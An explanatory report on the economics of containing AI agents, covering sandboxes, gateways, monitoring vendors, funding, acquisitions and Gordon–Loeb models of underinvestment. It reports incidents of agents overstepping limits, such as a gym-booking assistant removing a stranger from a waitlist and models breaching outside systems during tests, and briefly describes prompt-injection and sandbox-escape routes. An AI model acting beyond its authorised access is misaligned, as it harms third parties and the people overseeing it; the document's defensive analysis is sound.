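# Commercial Incentives in the Market for Containing AI Agents

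## What is agent containment, and who sells it?

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes actions through other software with little or no human approval of each step. Unlike a chatbot, which writes an answer for a person to use, an agent can open files, run programs and send messages itself, often with the access rights of the employee who started it. Six national cyber-security agencies make the same distinction in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), between generative AI, which produces text and images for people, and agentic AI, which connects a language model to other software and takes actions.

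Agent containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach, do or damage, together with the means to detect and stop it. Some of the trouble it guards against is mundane. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that was booking gym classes in Australia. It altered the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list. Its user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Outsiders can also hijack an agent, usually through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent will read. The six agencies give the example of a phishing e-mail that leads a mail-monitoring agent to download malware. *Mint Security raises $35M to stop AI agents going off script* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that agents using models from OpenAI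 and Anthropic have broken into outside companies during the developers' own tests.

Several parties have a stake in these limits. The model developer trains the AI model that the agent runs on. The deployer puts the agent to work, in its own business or in a product for others. A vendor sells containment products, and may sell models as well. A third party is someone harmed by an agent they didn't build, buy or run, such as the customer on the gym's waiting list.

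### One coding agent, layer by layer

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that fails its tests. The agent must read the code, run the tests, perhaps download a missing component, look up the bug report in the company's ticket system and save the fix. Claude Code, a coding agent whose controls Anthropic documents publicly, shows how the containment layers closest to the agent work. Other companies' products provide the other layers.

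To run the tests, the agent has to run commands on the developer's computer. It runs them in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits. A command in the sandbox can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and any program it starts has the same limits. When a command first needs an internet address that nobody has approved, Claude Code asks the developer or, in its automatic mode, has a second model review the request.

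Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox has to limit access to both files and the network. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the developer's SSH keys, which open other servers. If it had unrestricted file access, it could escape the sandbox and reach the network. For instance, a command might write to a start-up file or a settings file that later commands read, giving itself more access on the next run.

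Anthropic lists many gaps in Claude Code's sandbox. The sandbox is off by default and does not work on native Windows. On other systems, if a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs without it. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. Depending on the mode, the retry needs approval from the user, approval from a classifier model, or no approval. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files also run outside the sandbox, as do local MCP servers, which connect the agent to other software. An administrator can close several of these gaps by forcing the sandbox on, forbidding retries outside it, and making Claude Code quit when the sandbox cannot start. A stricter option is to run the whole program in a separate virtual machine. E2B, a firm that rents out sandboxes, gives every agent session a small virtual machine with its own kernel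 (the core of an operating system), so a hijacked agent controls a rented machine rather than the developer's laptop.

Permission rules, a separate control from the sandbox, govern how the agent reads and edits code. According to a University of Vermont guide to Claude Code, Claude Code checks the permission rules before any tool runs, while the kernel enforces the sandbox rules whatever a command does. A team that blocks a folder only in the sandbox settings therefore has not blocked it for the agent's own reading tool.

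Credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, need separate protection because an agent that holds a key can do whatever the key allows. Claude Code can hide listed keys from sandboxed commands. In October 2026, E2B released a product that keeps keys outside the sandbox and adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without holding the key. In November, E2B added a signed identity for each sandbox, which lets a company's servers check which sandbox is making a request and decide what it may access. Large companies have many credentials to protect. *Cyera buys Oasis Security for $1bn to police AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that non-human identities, the accounts that machines and agents log in with, grew by nearly 500% in six months inside big companies. The figure comes from Cyera, a data-security firm that was then buying a company that manages such accounts, so it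 had a commercial interest in publicizing their growth.

The agent's request to the ticket system leaves the developer's computer. A gateway on that path filters tool calls, the requests an agent makes to have other software do something. The start-up Onyx sells one. *Onyx raises $113M to keep humans in control of AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a product that sits between a company's agents and the systems they access, inspects every action before it takes effect and blocks the bad ones. Another start-up, AIR Security, checks the add-ons. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reports that its firewall examines skills, plugins and MCP servers for malicious instructions and excessive permissions.

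Gateways exist because an agent can do damage without breaking any access rules. Otto (2026), in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, relays an example from Kunal Anand, chief product officer of the network and security company F5. An attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invitation. The agent processes the invitation, with no click and no human review, and exposes files and passwords in every system it can reach. It had permission for each step. F5's answer is to block the hidden instruction in transit while the agent continues to read the invitation and do its job. That requires some knowledge of what the agent is supposed to be doing, which F5's gateway cannot get from traffic alone, as Anand admits. He says that Zenity, the start-up F5 is buying, understands agents but can enforce rules only as far as its connections to other platforms allow. His account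 of the two products' limits is plausible, but he works for a company that is about to sell both.

Monitoring covers what the other layers let through. Zenity's software maps the agents in a company's network, records the tools and data each can reach, and flags excessive access, such as permission to change a database the agent only needs to read. When an agent breaks a rule, the software logs the chain of reasoning that led to the breach and the user session that launched the agent. *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the software then either blocks the action or shuts the agent down, depending on how serious the breach is.

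The stop control, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists alongside live monitoring, alerts and logs, shuts the agent down. It only limits further damage. If the coding agent has already deleted the production database, stopping it does not bring the data back, and the same was true of the place on the gym's waiting list. The inner layers therefore matter even to a deployer with excellent monitoring.

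### The sellers, and what else they sell

No company makes its living from containment in this full sense. Most sellers earn their money from a related business, and that business affects which layer of containment they offer and how hard they promote it.

Containment helps model developers sell the use of their models, because an agent that asks permission for every command is tiresome to use. Anthropic says that because the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits, Claude Code can run commands without asking for approval each time. But in Huxiu's *管住AI，成了一门新生意* (2026), a Chinese report on the business of keeping AI in check, an engineer who builds agents says that any added restriction may degrade other functions, so model developers add restrictions cautiously. Huxiu also interviewed a start-up founder, who says that a developer's safeguards protect only its own models, which leaves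 gaps for a company that uses several. The founder sells third-party security and so has an interest in stressing this. Anthropic's sandbox is a partial exception, since the company publishes the underlying package as open source.

Cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest) rent out computers by the hour or second, and a virtual machine from any of them can serve as a sandbox. They benefit when customers use more computing. They also own much of the infrastructure through which companies' software exchanges data, and Gartner (2026), which sells market research to technology buyers, expects the big vendors of such infrastructure to keep their lead in gateways. Microsoft also has a stake in the market through its investment fund M12, which backed the security start-up HiddenLayer.

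Specialist sandbox firms compete with the large cloud providers mainly on speed. A conventional cloud machine takes between 30 seconds and many minutes to start, whereas Daytona can have one ready in 60 milliseconds, according to its chief executive, Ivan Burazin, in *Daytona, a startup building the 'agentic cloud,' valued at $1 billion* (Kahn, 2026). Daytona stores snapshots of ready-made machines on its servers and resumes them on demand. Burazin conceded that the large cloud providers could match this if they rebuilt enough of their infrastructure. Daytona's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and many of the leading AI companies use its sandboxes for training and testing, in which a model attempts the same task repeatedly. About 70% of Daytona's revenue comes from this kind of work, according to *Daytona's $1B Bet* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026), an investment newsletter and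 a weaker source than the others. One of Daytona's investors pitches its sandboxes as "computers for agents", as necessary to them as laptops are to office workers, rather than pitching it as a security company (Zakin and Zhang, *A Computer for Every Agent*, 2026).

Modal is larger and sells sandboxes as one product among several. It also rents out graphics chips for running and training AI models, drawing on spare capacity from more than 20 cloud providers. *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions that the OpenAI agent that breached the AI company Hugging Face in July also compromised a Modal account. E2B is the most specialised of the three and reports two billion sandboxes started by October 2026. All three sell isolation but charge for computing time, so they earn more when customers run more agents for longer.

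Established security companies enter this market with firewalls, identity systems and monitoring software already installed at thousands of customers. F5 handles network traffic, so it offers controls that sit in the path of that traffic. Cyera tracks where a company's sensitive data is stored, and it bought a firm that governs the accounts that can access it. Forrester's *Securing AI’s M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* says such companies buy start-ups to gain staff, to get a product sooner than they could build one, and above all to avoid being the only major vendor without a story about AI security. That last motive has little to do with how well the product contains agents.

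Agent-security start-ups such as Onyx, Mint and Zenity have no older business to protect. They sell inventory tools, gateways and monitoring for agents, and they depend on companies seeing agents as dangerous enough to need a separate product. They lack the established vendors' sales channels, as the Chinese founder in Huxiu's report admits of small firms like hers. Larger companies end up buying many of them. Model developers are also becoming buyers. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) lists Anthropic and Cohere among the companies that announced significant security deals in October 2026, a month with 37 such deals in all.

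### How large is the market?

The most widely circulated figure is Gartner's forecast that spending on "securing AI" will be $2.8 billion in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. The forecast covers much more than agents. *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027* (Tarre, 2026) explains that it includes tools that protect AI models, AI applications and employees' use of AI, but not security products that merely use AI. The named segments for 2026 are application security ($508 million), control of how staff use AI ($433 million), governance platforms ($275 million) and gateways ($251 million). The remaining $1,368 million, nearly half of the total, is listed as "other", and sandbox computing is not a named segment.

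Even the full $2.8 billion is only a little over 1% of the $244 billion that Gartner's own analysts forecast for all information security spending in 2026 (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025, *Forecast*).

Adding sandbox revenue to Gartner's total would be misleading. Much of what customers buy from sandbox companies is a place for agents to work or models to train, which they would need even if agents were perfectly safe. Modal's sandboxes alone bring in $300 million a year, more than Gartner's estimate for all AI gateways worldwide. Meta's personal agent Muse runs a computer for every chat, and by Burazin's rough estimate it would need $2.8 billion worth of sandboxes to serve 100 million users, which would match Gartner's total for the whole market in 2026.

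Investors have put most of their money into computing companies. Modal raised $355 million in May 2026 and $750 million in October, and Daytona raised $24 million in February and $60 million in October. E2B last announced a round in July 2025, for $21 million. Among the security firms, Onyx raised $113 million in July, HiddenLayer $100 million in September, and Obsidian Security, which monitors agents inside business software, $85 million in August. Straiker ($64 million), AIR Security ($50 million), Bay ($50 million) and Mint ($35 million) raised less. These seven security rounds total about $500 million, less than half the total of Modal's two rounds.

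Valuations from such rounds need careful reading, as do revenue figures. Stanciuc gives Modal's valuation in May as $4.65 billion, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the round came in two parts and that the first investors paid a price based on $2.5 billion. By October the valuation was $15.75 billion. Stanciuc also writes that Modal earns more than $1 billion a year, but the chief executive's announcement, *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D* (Bernhardsson, 2026), describes this as an annualized run rate, which is recent revenue multiplied out to a year. Because Modal has grown fifteenfold in twelve months, its run rate is far higher than what customers actually paid over those months.

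Acquisitions give a third measure. The table combines Forrester's list, which covers the eighteen months to autumn 2025, with the main 2026 deals that have reported prices. The price for SGNL comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026), and the price for Entro comes from Deutscher's *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M* (2026).

| Buyer | Company bought | Price ($ million) | What the buyer gains | Source |
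|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To autumn 2025* | | | | |
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | 650 | A product line for protecting AI systems | Forrester |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about 500 (estimate) | Testing of AI models | Forrester |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | 300–350 | Governance of AI use | Forrester |
| Check Point | Lakera | about 300 | Guardrails for running models and agents | Forrester |
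| CrowdStrike | Pangea | 260 | Detection of attacks on AI | Forrester |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about 250 | Monitoring of generative AI use | Forrester |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | 180 | Defences around running models | Forrester |
| Tenable | Apex Security | about 105 | Risk management for AI systems | Forrester |
| *2026* | | | | |
| CrowdStrike | SGNL | 740 | Access control for people, machines and agents | Infosecurity Magazine |
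| SailPoint | Entro | 200 (reported) | Agent security | Deutscher |
| Cyera | Oasis Security | about 1,000 | Control of the accounts agents use | Dina |
| F5 | Zenity | about 700 | Monitoring and control of agents | Deutscher |

Forrester says its eight deals total "upwards of $2.0 billion", but the prices it lists, several of which are estimates, add up to at least $2.5 billion. The four deals of 2026 total about $2.6 billion. The Oasis price is partly in shares, with roughly $700 million in cash, so a reader may see either the full price or only the cash portion. News reports on these deals sometimes include larger ones that do not belong in the count, such as CrowdStrike's $43.9 billion purchase of Zscaler, which is an expansion into network security generally.

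The prices also reflect expectations more than present sales. F5 is paying about $700 million for Zenity and expects it to add $20 million to revenue in the current financial year, though F5 will own the company for only part of that year. Like venture funding, a purchase price is a one-time payment made in the hope of later revenue. Deployers spend a much smaller sum on containing their agents, and none of these figures isolates it.

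### Three terms from economics

Whether that spending is enough depends partly on incentives. Economists call a loss that falls on someone outside a transaction an externality. In the gym assistant example, the user got a class and the assistant's maker got a customer, but a stranger lost a place on the waiting list.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. A driver with full damage cover on a rental car will squeeze it into a parking space they would avoid in their own car. A deployer may likewise take less care if its insurer or supplier pays for an agent's mistakes.

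Adverse selection occurs when one side of a market cannot tell good products or customers from bad ones, and the market attracts the worst of them. In the classic case, used cars, buyers who cannot spot a faulty car will pay only an average price. Owners of sound cars then decline to sell, so faulty ones make up a growing share of the cars for sale. Insurers face the problem as sellers, since the people most eager to buy a policy are often those who expect to claim on it.

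## Who pays for containment today?

Model developers pay to contain their own models in training and testing, and they build safeguards into the products they sell. Deployers pay for sandboxes, gateways and monitoring, and for staff time to check what agents do. When a tool is free or sells below cost, the vendor or its investors pay. Much of this spending involves no sale that could be counted.

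### Model developers

A developer needs containment long before it has a customer. Training a coding agent means repeatedly letting a model run code that nobody has read, and testing its hacking skills means giving it systems to attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the controls the company runs on its own systems, including sandboxes for training and testing, automated monitoring that examines agents' activity after the event, classifiers that block certain actions, and reviews of proposed code changes. Controls that a developer builds for itself involve no sale, so a forecast of product revenue would miss them.

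These controls sometimes fail, and repairs cost money too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that some safeguards had been deliberately switched off for the tests, and that an error in an outside organisation's test environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic blamed its operational security as well as the models' behaviour, changed some of its practices within a month, and planned an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models. A developer that tests models in someone else's environment has to pay either to check that environment or to clean up after a failure.

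How much developers spend in total is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. That duty doesn't require any particular safety budget.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats harms, including those from rogue agents, as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the harm to everyone else. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University who keeps a public register of AI harms, wants the company to publish a second risk statement covering that harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down its willingness to make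 real sacrifices for safety. His ten main takeaways include $131 billion of cash on hand and roughly $800 billion of computing commitments, but no sum for safety or security. A prospectus has to attract investors, so its tone is weak evidence of what the company spends. The cash figure suggests that Anthropic could afford much more containment, though it has already committed large sums to computing.

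Anthropic has published one relevant figure, which measures computing power rather than dollars. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public see how developers divide their computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and research driven by AI itself took about 12%.

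The 6% is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week, and it cannot be used to estimate containment spending. It includes safety research with no direct connection to containment, but it omits salaries and may omit monitoring of agents that do ordinary company work, since that monitoring is not research computing.

### What deployers budget

For *The New Security Agenda*, Zhang and Colby (2026) surveyed 100 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees, and 87% expected their security spending to rise. The survey comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and security companies and so gains when those budgets grow. Even a random sample of 100 people would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

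Respondents attributed the increase mainly to attackers who use AI and to the openings that a company's own AI systems create for attackers. Only the second is a reason to buy containment. All seven of the most popular projects for 2027 involve AI, but the one most often ranked first was automating the security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks and investigates alerts. A company doing that is buying AI to do security work, and may well end up with more agents to contain. Some teams ranked protecting their own AI systems first.

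Most of the extra money will go on tools, but Zhang and Colby found that nearly half of the security chiefs expected to add staff, and only 4% expected cuts. Because the survey covers intentions, it indicates the direction of spending but not how much any company will spend on agents.

Vendors' customer counts are even weaker evidence. VentureBeat reported in 2025 that, by E2B's own count, 88% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, had signed up for its platform. E2B had a free tier at the time, so a company could have been counted because one engineer opened a free account.

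### A year's bill for ten developers

Sandbox companies publish their prices, so it is possible to work out part of a deployer's bill. Suppose a team of ten software developers runs coding agents in E2B's rented sandboxes instead of on their own laptops, 230 days a year. Each developer's agents use a total of 20 hours of sandbox time a day, for example four agents running for five hours each. Each sandbox has four virtual processors and 8 gibibytes (GiB) of memory, which is more than E2B's default, because building and testing a real program needs more processing power and memory than running a short script.

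E2B charges $0.0504 an hour for each virtual processor and $0.0162 an hour for each GiB of memory. A sandbox with four virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory costs 4 × $0.0504 + 8 × $0.0162 = $0.3312 an hour. The team uses 10 × 230 × 20 = 46,000 hours a year, so it pays $15,235 for usage. The Pro plan's listed base fee of $150 a month adds $1,800 a year.

The other two lines rest on assumptions rather than published prices. Suppose that a gateway and monitoring together cost $100 a month per developer, and that each developer spends half an hour a day on oversight, such as deciding on agents' access requests, following up alerts and checking what the agents touched. This is in addition to the code review that the team would do anyway. An hour of a developer's time costs the employer $100.

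| Item | Calculation | Cost per year | Share of bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox time | 46,000 hours × $0.3312, plus $1,800 in plan fees | $17,035 | 12% |
| Security subscriptions (assumed price) | 10 developers × $100 × 12 months | $12,000 | 8% |
| Staff review (assumed hours and wage) | 1,150 hours × $100 | $115,000 | 80% |
| Total | | $144,035 | 100% |

Staff review is by far the largest cost, and only a large change in the assumptions would alter that. Sandbox time would overtake it only if review fell below about four and a half minutes a day, and subscriptions would overtake it only if they cost more than $950 per developer per month. The bill leaves out the charge for using the AI model itself, setup work, and any losses when containment fails.

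Choosing a cheaper sandbox provider makes little difference to the total bill. Northflank, a competitor of E2B, published a comparison in May 2026 that lists its own processor time at a third of E2B's rate and its memory at about half. At those rates, the same sandbox hours would cost about $6,100, saving roughly 6% of the total bill. According to the *Sandbox Pricing Calculator*, a web tool that compares providers, E2B and Daytona charge for the whole time a sandbox is running, while Modal charges only for processor time in active use. A coding agent spends much of its time waiting for the model to reply, so a provider that charges only for active use can be cheaper even if its hourly rate is higher. E2B's customers can get some of the same benefit by pausing idle sandboxes, since E2B does not charge for paused ones.

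A stricter security policy can add more to the price than a team saves by shopping around. E2B's Enterprise plan, which costs at least $3,000 a month, offers sandboxes inside the customer's own cloud account. On that plan, this team's sandbox spending would more than double, to at least $36,000 a year.

Sandbox time would become the largest cost if each developer kept slightly more than six agents running round the clock every working day and still spent only half an hour on review. Each minute of review would then cover about five hours of agent time, compared with 40 minutes in the original example. The bill would look low for the amount of work done, mainly because people were checking so little of it. Chakravorti argues that AI's productivity benefits look too large when companies ignore the cost of checking the work, and notes that Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that human oversight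 can fail under pressure to be more productive. Review is also the easiest cost to cut because there is no contract to cancel.

### Free tools and bundled safeguards

Deployers can avoid the sandbox charge. Anthropic's sandbox package is open source, and VentureBeat reported that companies can run E2B's entire platform on their own servers without paying for it. They still need servers and someone to maintain them. E2B's chief executive, Vasek Mlejnsky, told VentureBeat that a company building such a system from scratch would need five to ten engineers and at least $500,000 a year. His company sells an alternative to building one, but his figure looks low if anything, because it allows only $50,000 to $100,000 per engineer.

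Vendors give software away because some free users later pay for hosting or support, and because a widely used format makes it harder for a rival format to catch on. Investors cover the costs until paying customers do. But a low price alone doesn't show that a vendor is losing money. Northflank may have cheaper hardware than E2B or accept a thinner margin.

Bundling hides the price more thoroughly. Claude Code comes with a sandbox at no separate charge, so a customer can't see how much of the bill pays for it. Even Anthropic couldn't give a single correct figure, because the sandbox serves both safety and convenience, and there is no single right way to divide its engineers' salaries between the two. Accountants call a shared expense like this a joint cost. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) similarly explains that safety research stays inside the company instead of moving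 to its new charitable fund because the research has commercial value as well as public benefit.

Bundles also make it harder to sell a better product separately. Suppose a cloud provider charges $100 a month to host an agent, and $8 of that covers its built-in sandbox. A specialist sells a stronger sandbox for $10 a month. It costs only $2 more than the built-in one, but a customer who wants it pays an extra $10, because the provider will not refund the $8. Many customers will settle for what they already have. In *Sandboxes*, the newsletter writer crystalxtang thinks smaller teams will do this because they gain little from a separate provider for ordinary work.

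Even so, bundling has the advantage of giving a sandbox to deployers that would never have looked for one, although someone may still need to turn it on.

### Who bears the cost in the end

A company that pays for containment may be able to recover the money from its customers. Economists analyse this in the same way as a tax, where the person who sends the money to the government may bear little of the burden. In a competitive market, when every seller's cost per unit goes up by a small amount, the share that buyers bear through higher prices is approximately

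buyers' share = *S* ÷ (*S* + *D*)

Here *S* is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises by 1%, and *D* is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases in response to the same rise. If *S* is 2 and *D* is 1, buyers bear two-thirds of an added cost. A safeguard that adds three cents to the cost of each agent task would then raise the price by two cents, and sellers would absorb the remaining cent. The more easily buyers can do without the product, the more of the cost sellers absorb. Without measured values of *S* and *D* for AI agents, the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

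A developer has an immediate reason to raise its price when containment adds a cost that grows with use, such as a second model that checks every action an agent takes. A one-off research project on containment does not make the next task more expensive to run, so the developer has no immediate reason to raise its price for it. Shareholders bear the cost of the research at first, and may recover it later if the research makes the product easier to sell.

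Who pays also depends on whether all sellers face the cost or only one. crystalxtang points out that agent platforms from both Anthropic and OpenAI let customers plug in sandboxes from different providers, and expects the cost of switching between them to approach zero. In Northflank's comparison, E2B and Daytona list identical rates for processors and memory, which is consistent with this. If only one sandbox company adds an expensive protection that customers don't notice, it can hardly charge more for it, so its investors pay. But if every sandbox company has to add the protection, they can all raise their prices, and customers will pay most of the cost.

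Deployers face the same problem in their own markets. A software company can build the cost of reviewing its agents' work into its prices if all its rivals review theirs too. If it reviews more carefully than they do, it may have to accept lower profits. Its employees can also bear some of the burden if they have to check agents' work without extra time for it. When a company skips containment, part of the harm can fall on a stranger, like the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list.

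### Sandboxes for safety and sandboxes for work

Much of the sandbox demand that has little to do with fear of agents comes from training. A developer that wants a model to attempt a task 10,000 times needs 10,000 clean, identical computers, even if it trusts the model. This kind of work reportedly brings in about 70% of Daytona's revenue.

E2B's customers in 2025 had similar needs. VentureBeat reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used E2B's sandboxes for training experiments that tried to replicate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. LMArena, a project that compares language models, had launched more than 230,000 sandboxes to test how well models build websites. The search company Perplexity used them to analyse data for paying subscribers, and Lindy, which automates office work, used them to run its users' own code. All these customers needed computers, but they also had good reason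 not to run unknown code on the servers that held their own data. Safety was therefore part of what they bought, even if it was not the main purpose.

A company's main reason for using sandboxes can change. crystalxtang describes an AI search company that first rented E2B's sandboxes to contain the untrusted code it ran. Its agents later needed long sessions and files that lasted between sessions, and the company eventually replaced E2B with its own system. By then it used the sandbox mostly as a place for agents to work, and it was spending on its own staff instead of a vendor.

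Stronger isolation doesn't cost customers more, at least at list prices. Daytona, by crystalxtang's account, uses containers, which are lighter than E2B's small virtual machines but usually share the host computer's kernel and so isolate programs less strongly. Daytona and E2B charge the same, while Northflank, which also sells isolation based on small virtual machines, charges much less than either. These prices suggest that customers may not be paying mainly for protection, though the stronger technology may also have become cheap to provide, and large customers negotiate their own rates.

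Even so, subtracting training from the total would not give a reliable figure for safety spending. The OpenAI agent that breached Hugging Face in July escaped from a test environment, and a developer that pays to isolate such environments more securely is buying containment.

### China: concern without a budget

Chinese vendors say that nearly everyone accepts the danger but few companies pay for protection. Liu Yan, founder of the AI-security start-up Hongdouye, told the Chinese outlet Dingjiao One (in an article republished by Huxiu) that many of the companies she meets don't yet use AI in their business, so they have no separate budget for securing it. Her account is more credible because sellers rarely volunteer that demand is weak, but it is one founder's impression, and her product is still in development.

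The contrast with America is sharp. In the same article, Chris Sestito, chief executive of the American start-up HiddenLayer, said the company's annual recurring revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, to tens of millions of dollars. Over 90% of that growth came from new customers, and its main buyers are financial firms and large technology companies. These are the company's own figures, but the customers behind them have already let AI into their systems and are paying to protect it.

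The market-research firm IDC nevertheless forecasts that revenue from AI security in China will grow by 50.5% a year from 2025 and reach 34 billion yuan (about $5 billion) in 2030, according to Huxiu. That implies a market of about 4.4 billion yuan in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Liu's account of customers who have no budget. IDC may be counting much more than the protection of agents, as Gartner does in its worldwide figure.

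The established Chinese security companies need a new source of income. IDC expects the country's ordinary network-security market to grow by only about 8.9% a year. Qi An Xin, one of the largest of these companies, lost 411 million yuan in the first half of 2026, and its revenue fell by 14%. Its competitor Sangfor returned to profit, but 55% of its revenue came from cloud computing and AI infrastructure. Sangfor's customers, like those of the American sandbox companies, were more willing to pay for computing than for protection.

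The way Chinese vendors charge also holds the market back. They currently do most of their work as individual projects, testing or protecting one customer's system for a fee. Projects are easy to start but need many staff, so a vendor can't grow quickly by doing more of them. Liu would prefer to charge for each security check an agent's software requests, much as model developers charge for each use of a model, but that only brings in money once customers' agents are doing a lot of work.

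Low use of AI explains part of the gap between concern and spending, so budgets should grow as Chinese companies give agents more access. Jiang, an agent engineer whom Dingjiao One also interviewed, doubts that more access alone will be enough. He compares security to preventive medicine, which everyone agrees is important but few people will keep paying for until they have been ill.

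## Why might a firm buy too little containment?

A company that puts off security, as people put off preventive medicine, makes a mistake that hurts itself. But even a company that spends the right amount to protect itself can buy too little containment, because it ignores the losses a failure would impose on others. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, makes the same point about cybersecurity in general.

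### The Gordon–Loeb model

Economists usually start from a model by two University of Maryland professors, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company has some information to protect, and a breach would cost it *L* dollars. If it spends *z* dollars on security, the chance of a breach falls to *S*(*z*), and each extra dollar reduces the chance by less than the dollar before. The company's total expected cost is

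*S*(*z*) × *L* + *z*

The company should keep spending while another dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar, and stop when the saving falls to a dollar. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a 2016 restatement of the model, states this rule as investing until marginal benefit equals marginal cost.

Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of formulas for *S*(*z*), the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% (exactly 1/*e*) of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing. A company with an expected loss of $100,000 should therefore spend at most about $37,000 to prevent it. With other formulas, the best amount can approach the whole expected loss.

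They also found that a company should not necessarily spend the most on its most vulnerable information, because that information may be too expensive to protect. An agent with access to everything could likewise be too expensive to contain, although its deployer could choose not to run it, an option the economic model doesn't include.

### A worked example

Suppose a breach would cost the company $1 million, and the chance of one after spending *z* dollars is

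*S*(*z*) = 0.1 ÷ (1 + *z*/10,000)

With no spending, the chance is 10% and the expected loss is $100,000. Once the company has spent *z* dollars, one more dollar reduces its expected loss by 10 ÷ (1 + *z*/10,000)² dollars. This reduction equals one dollar when 1 + *z*/10,000 is the square root of 10, or about 3.16, so the company should spend about $21,600.

If the same breach also costs third parties $3 million, one more dollar of containment saves the firm and third parties a combined 40 ÷ (1 + *z*/10,000)² dollars, and the best amount to spend rises to about $53,200. The table compares the two cases, with dollar amounts rounded to the nearest hundred.

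| Spending on containment | Chance of a breach | Company's expected loss | Third parties' expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| $21,600 (best for the company) | 3.2% | $31,600 | $94,900 | $148,100 |
| $53,200 (best for everyone) | 1.6% | $15,800 | $47,400 | $116,500 |

If the company raised its containment spending from the level that is best for itself to the level that is best for everyone, it would be about $15,800 worse off and third parties would be about $47,400 better off. Third parties could in principle pay the company to spend more and still come out ahead, but they seldom know beforehand whose agent will harm them, so they don't know whom to pay.

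Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, extended the original model to losses that fall on outsiders. They showed that a firm that counts all of these losses as its own should increase its security spending by no more than 37% of their expected value. In the example, the increase is $31,600, or about 11% of the $300,000 expected external loss.

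The gap between what a company would spend on containment and what would be best for everyone is widest when the company has little to lose. If a breach cost the company only $100,000 but cost third parties $3 million, the company's first dollar of containment would save it just one dollar, so it would have no reason to spend anything. The best amount for everyone would be about $45,700. A deployer whose agent mostly acts on other people's systems is in roughly this position.

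### What the model leaves out

Containment can slow an agent down, for example by making it wait for permission. Suppose that every dollar spent on containment also costs the company 50 cents in slower work. The best amount for the company to spend then falls from $21,600 to about $15,800, and the best amount for everyone falls from $53,200 to about $41,600. Some companies that seem to neglect containment may therefore have a sensible reason to spend less on it. Other controls speed up work. A company may want a sandbox that reduces permission requests even if it ignores everyone else's losses.

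The Gordon and Loeb model also leaves out reputation, unless the company counts it in *L*. *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model* (Farrow, 2016) describes *L* as a loss from any aspect of information security, such as confidentiality, integrity or availability. The model's user therefore has to decide what to include. A company that counts only repairs will get a much lower figure than one that also counts lost customers.

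The model also assumes that the company knows how much each dollar reduces the chance of a breach. For AI agents this is largely guesswork, and a bad guess can matter more than selfishness. A selfish company that believed the initial chance of a breach was 2% when it was really 10% would spend only about $4,100. If it had the same mistaken belief but cared about everyone's losses equally, it would spend about $18,300, which is still less than a selfish company that knew the true chance would spend.

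### Careless neighbours

The company in Gordon and Loeb's model controls its own risk, but when companies are connected, each one's risk depends partly on what the others do. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal call this interdependent security. One of their examples is an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but also carries bags transferred from another airline, which may not have screened them.

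Suppose two companies have agents that share data. Each company faces a 20% chance of a direct breach, which would cost it $1 million, and can eliminate that risk for $190,000. If one company is unprotected, the other faces an additional 10% chance that a breach will spread to it. A second breach adds nothing to a company's loss.

- If both companies pay, each bears a cost of $190,000.
- If neither pays, each has a 28% chance of a breach and an expected loss of $280,000.
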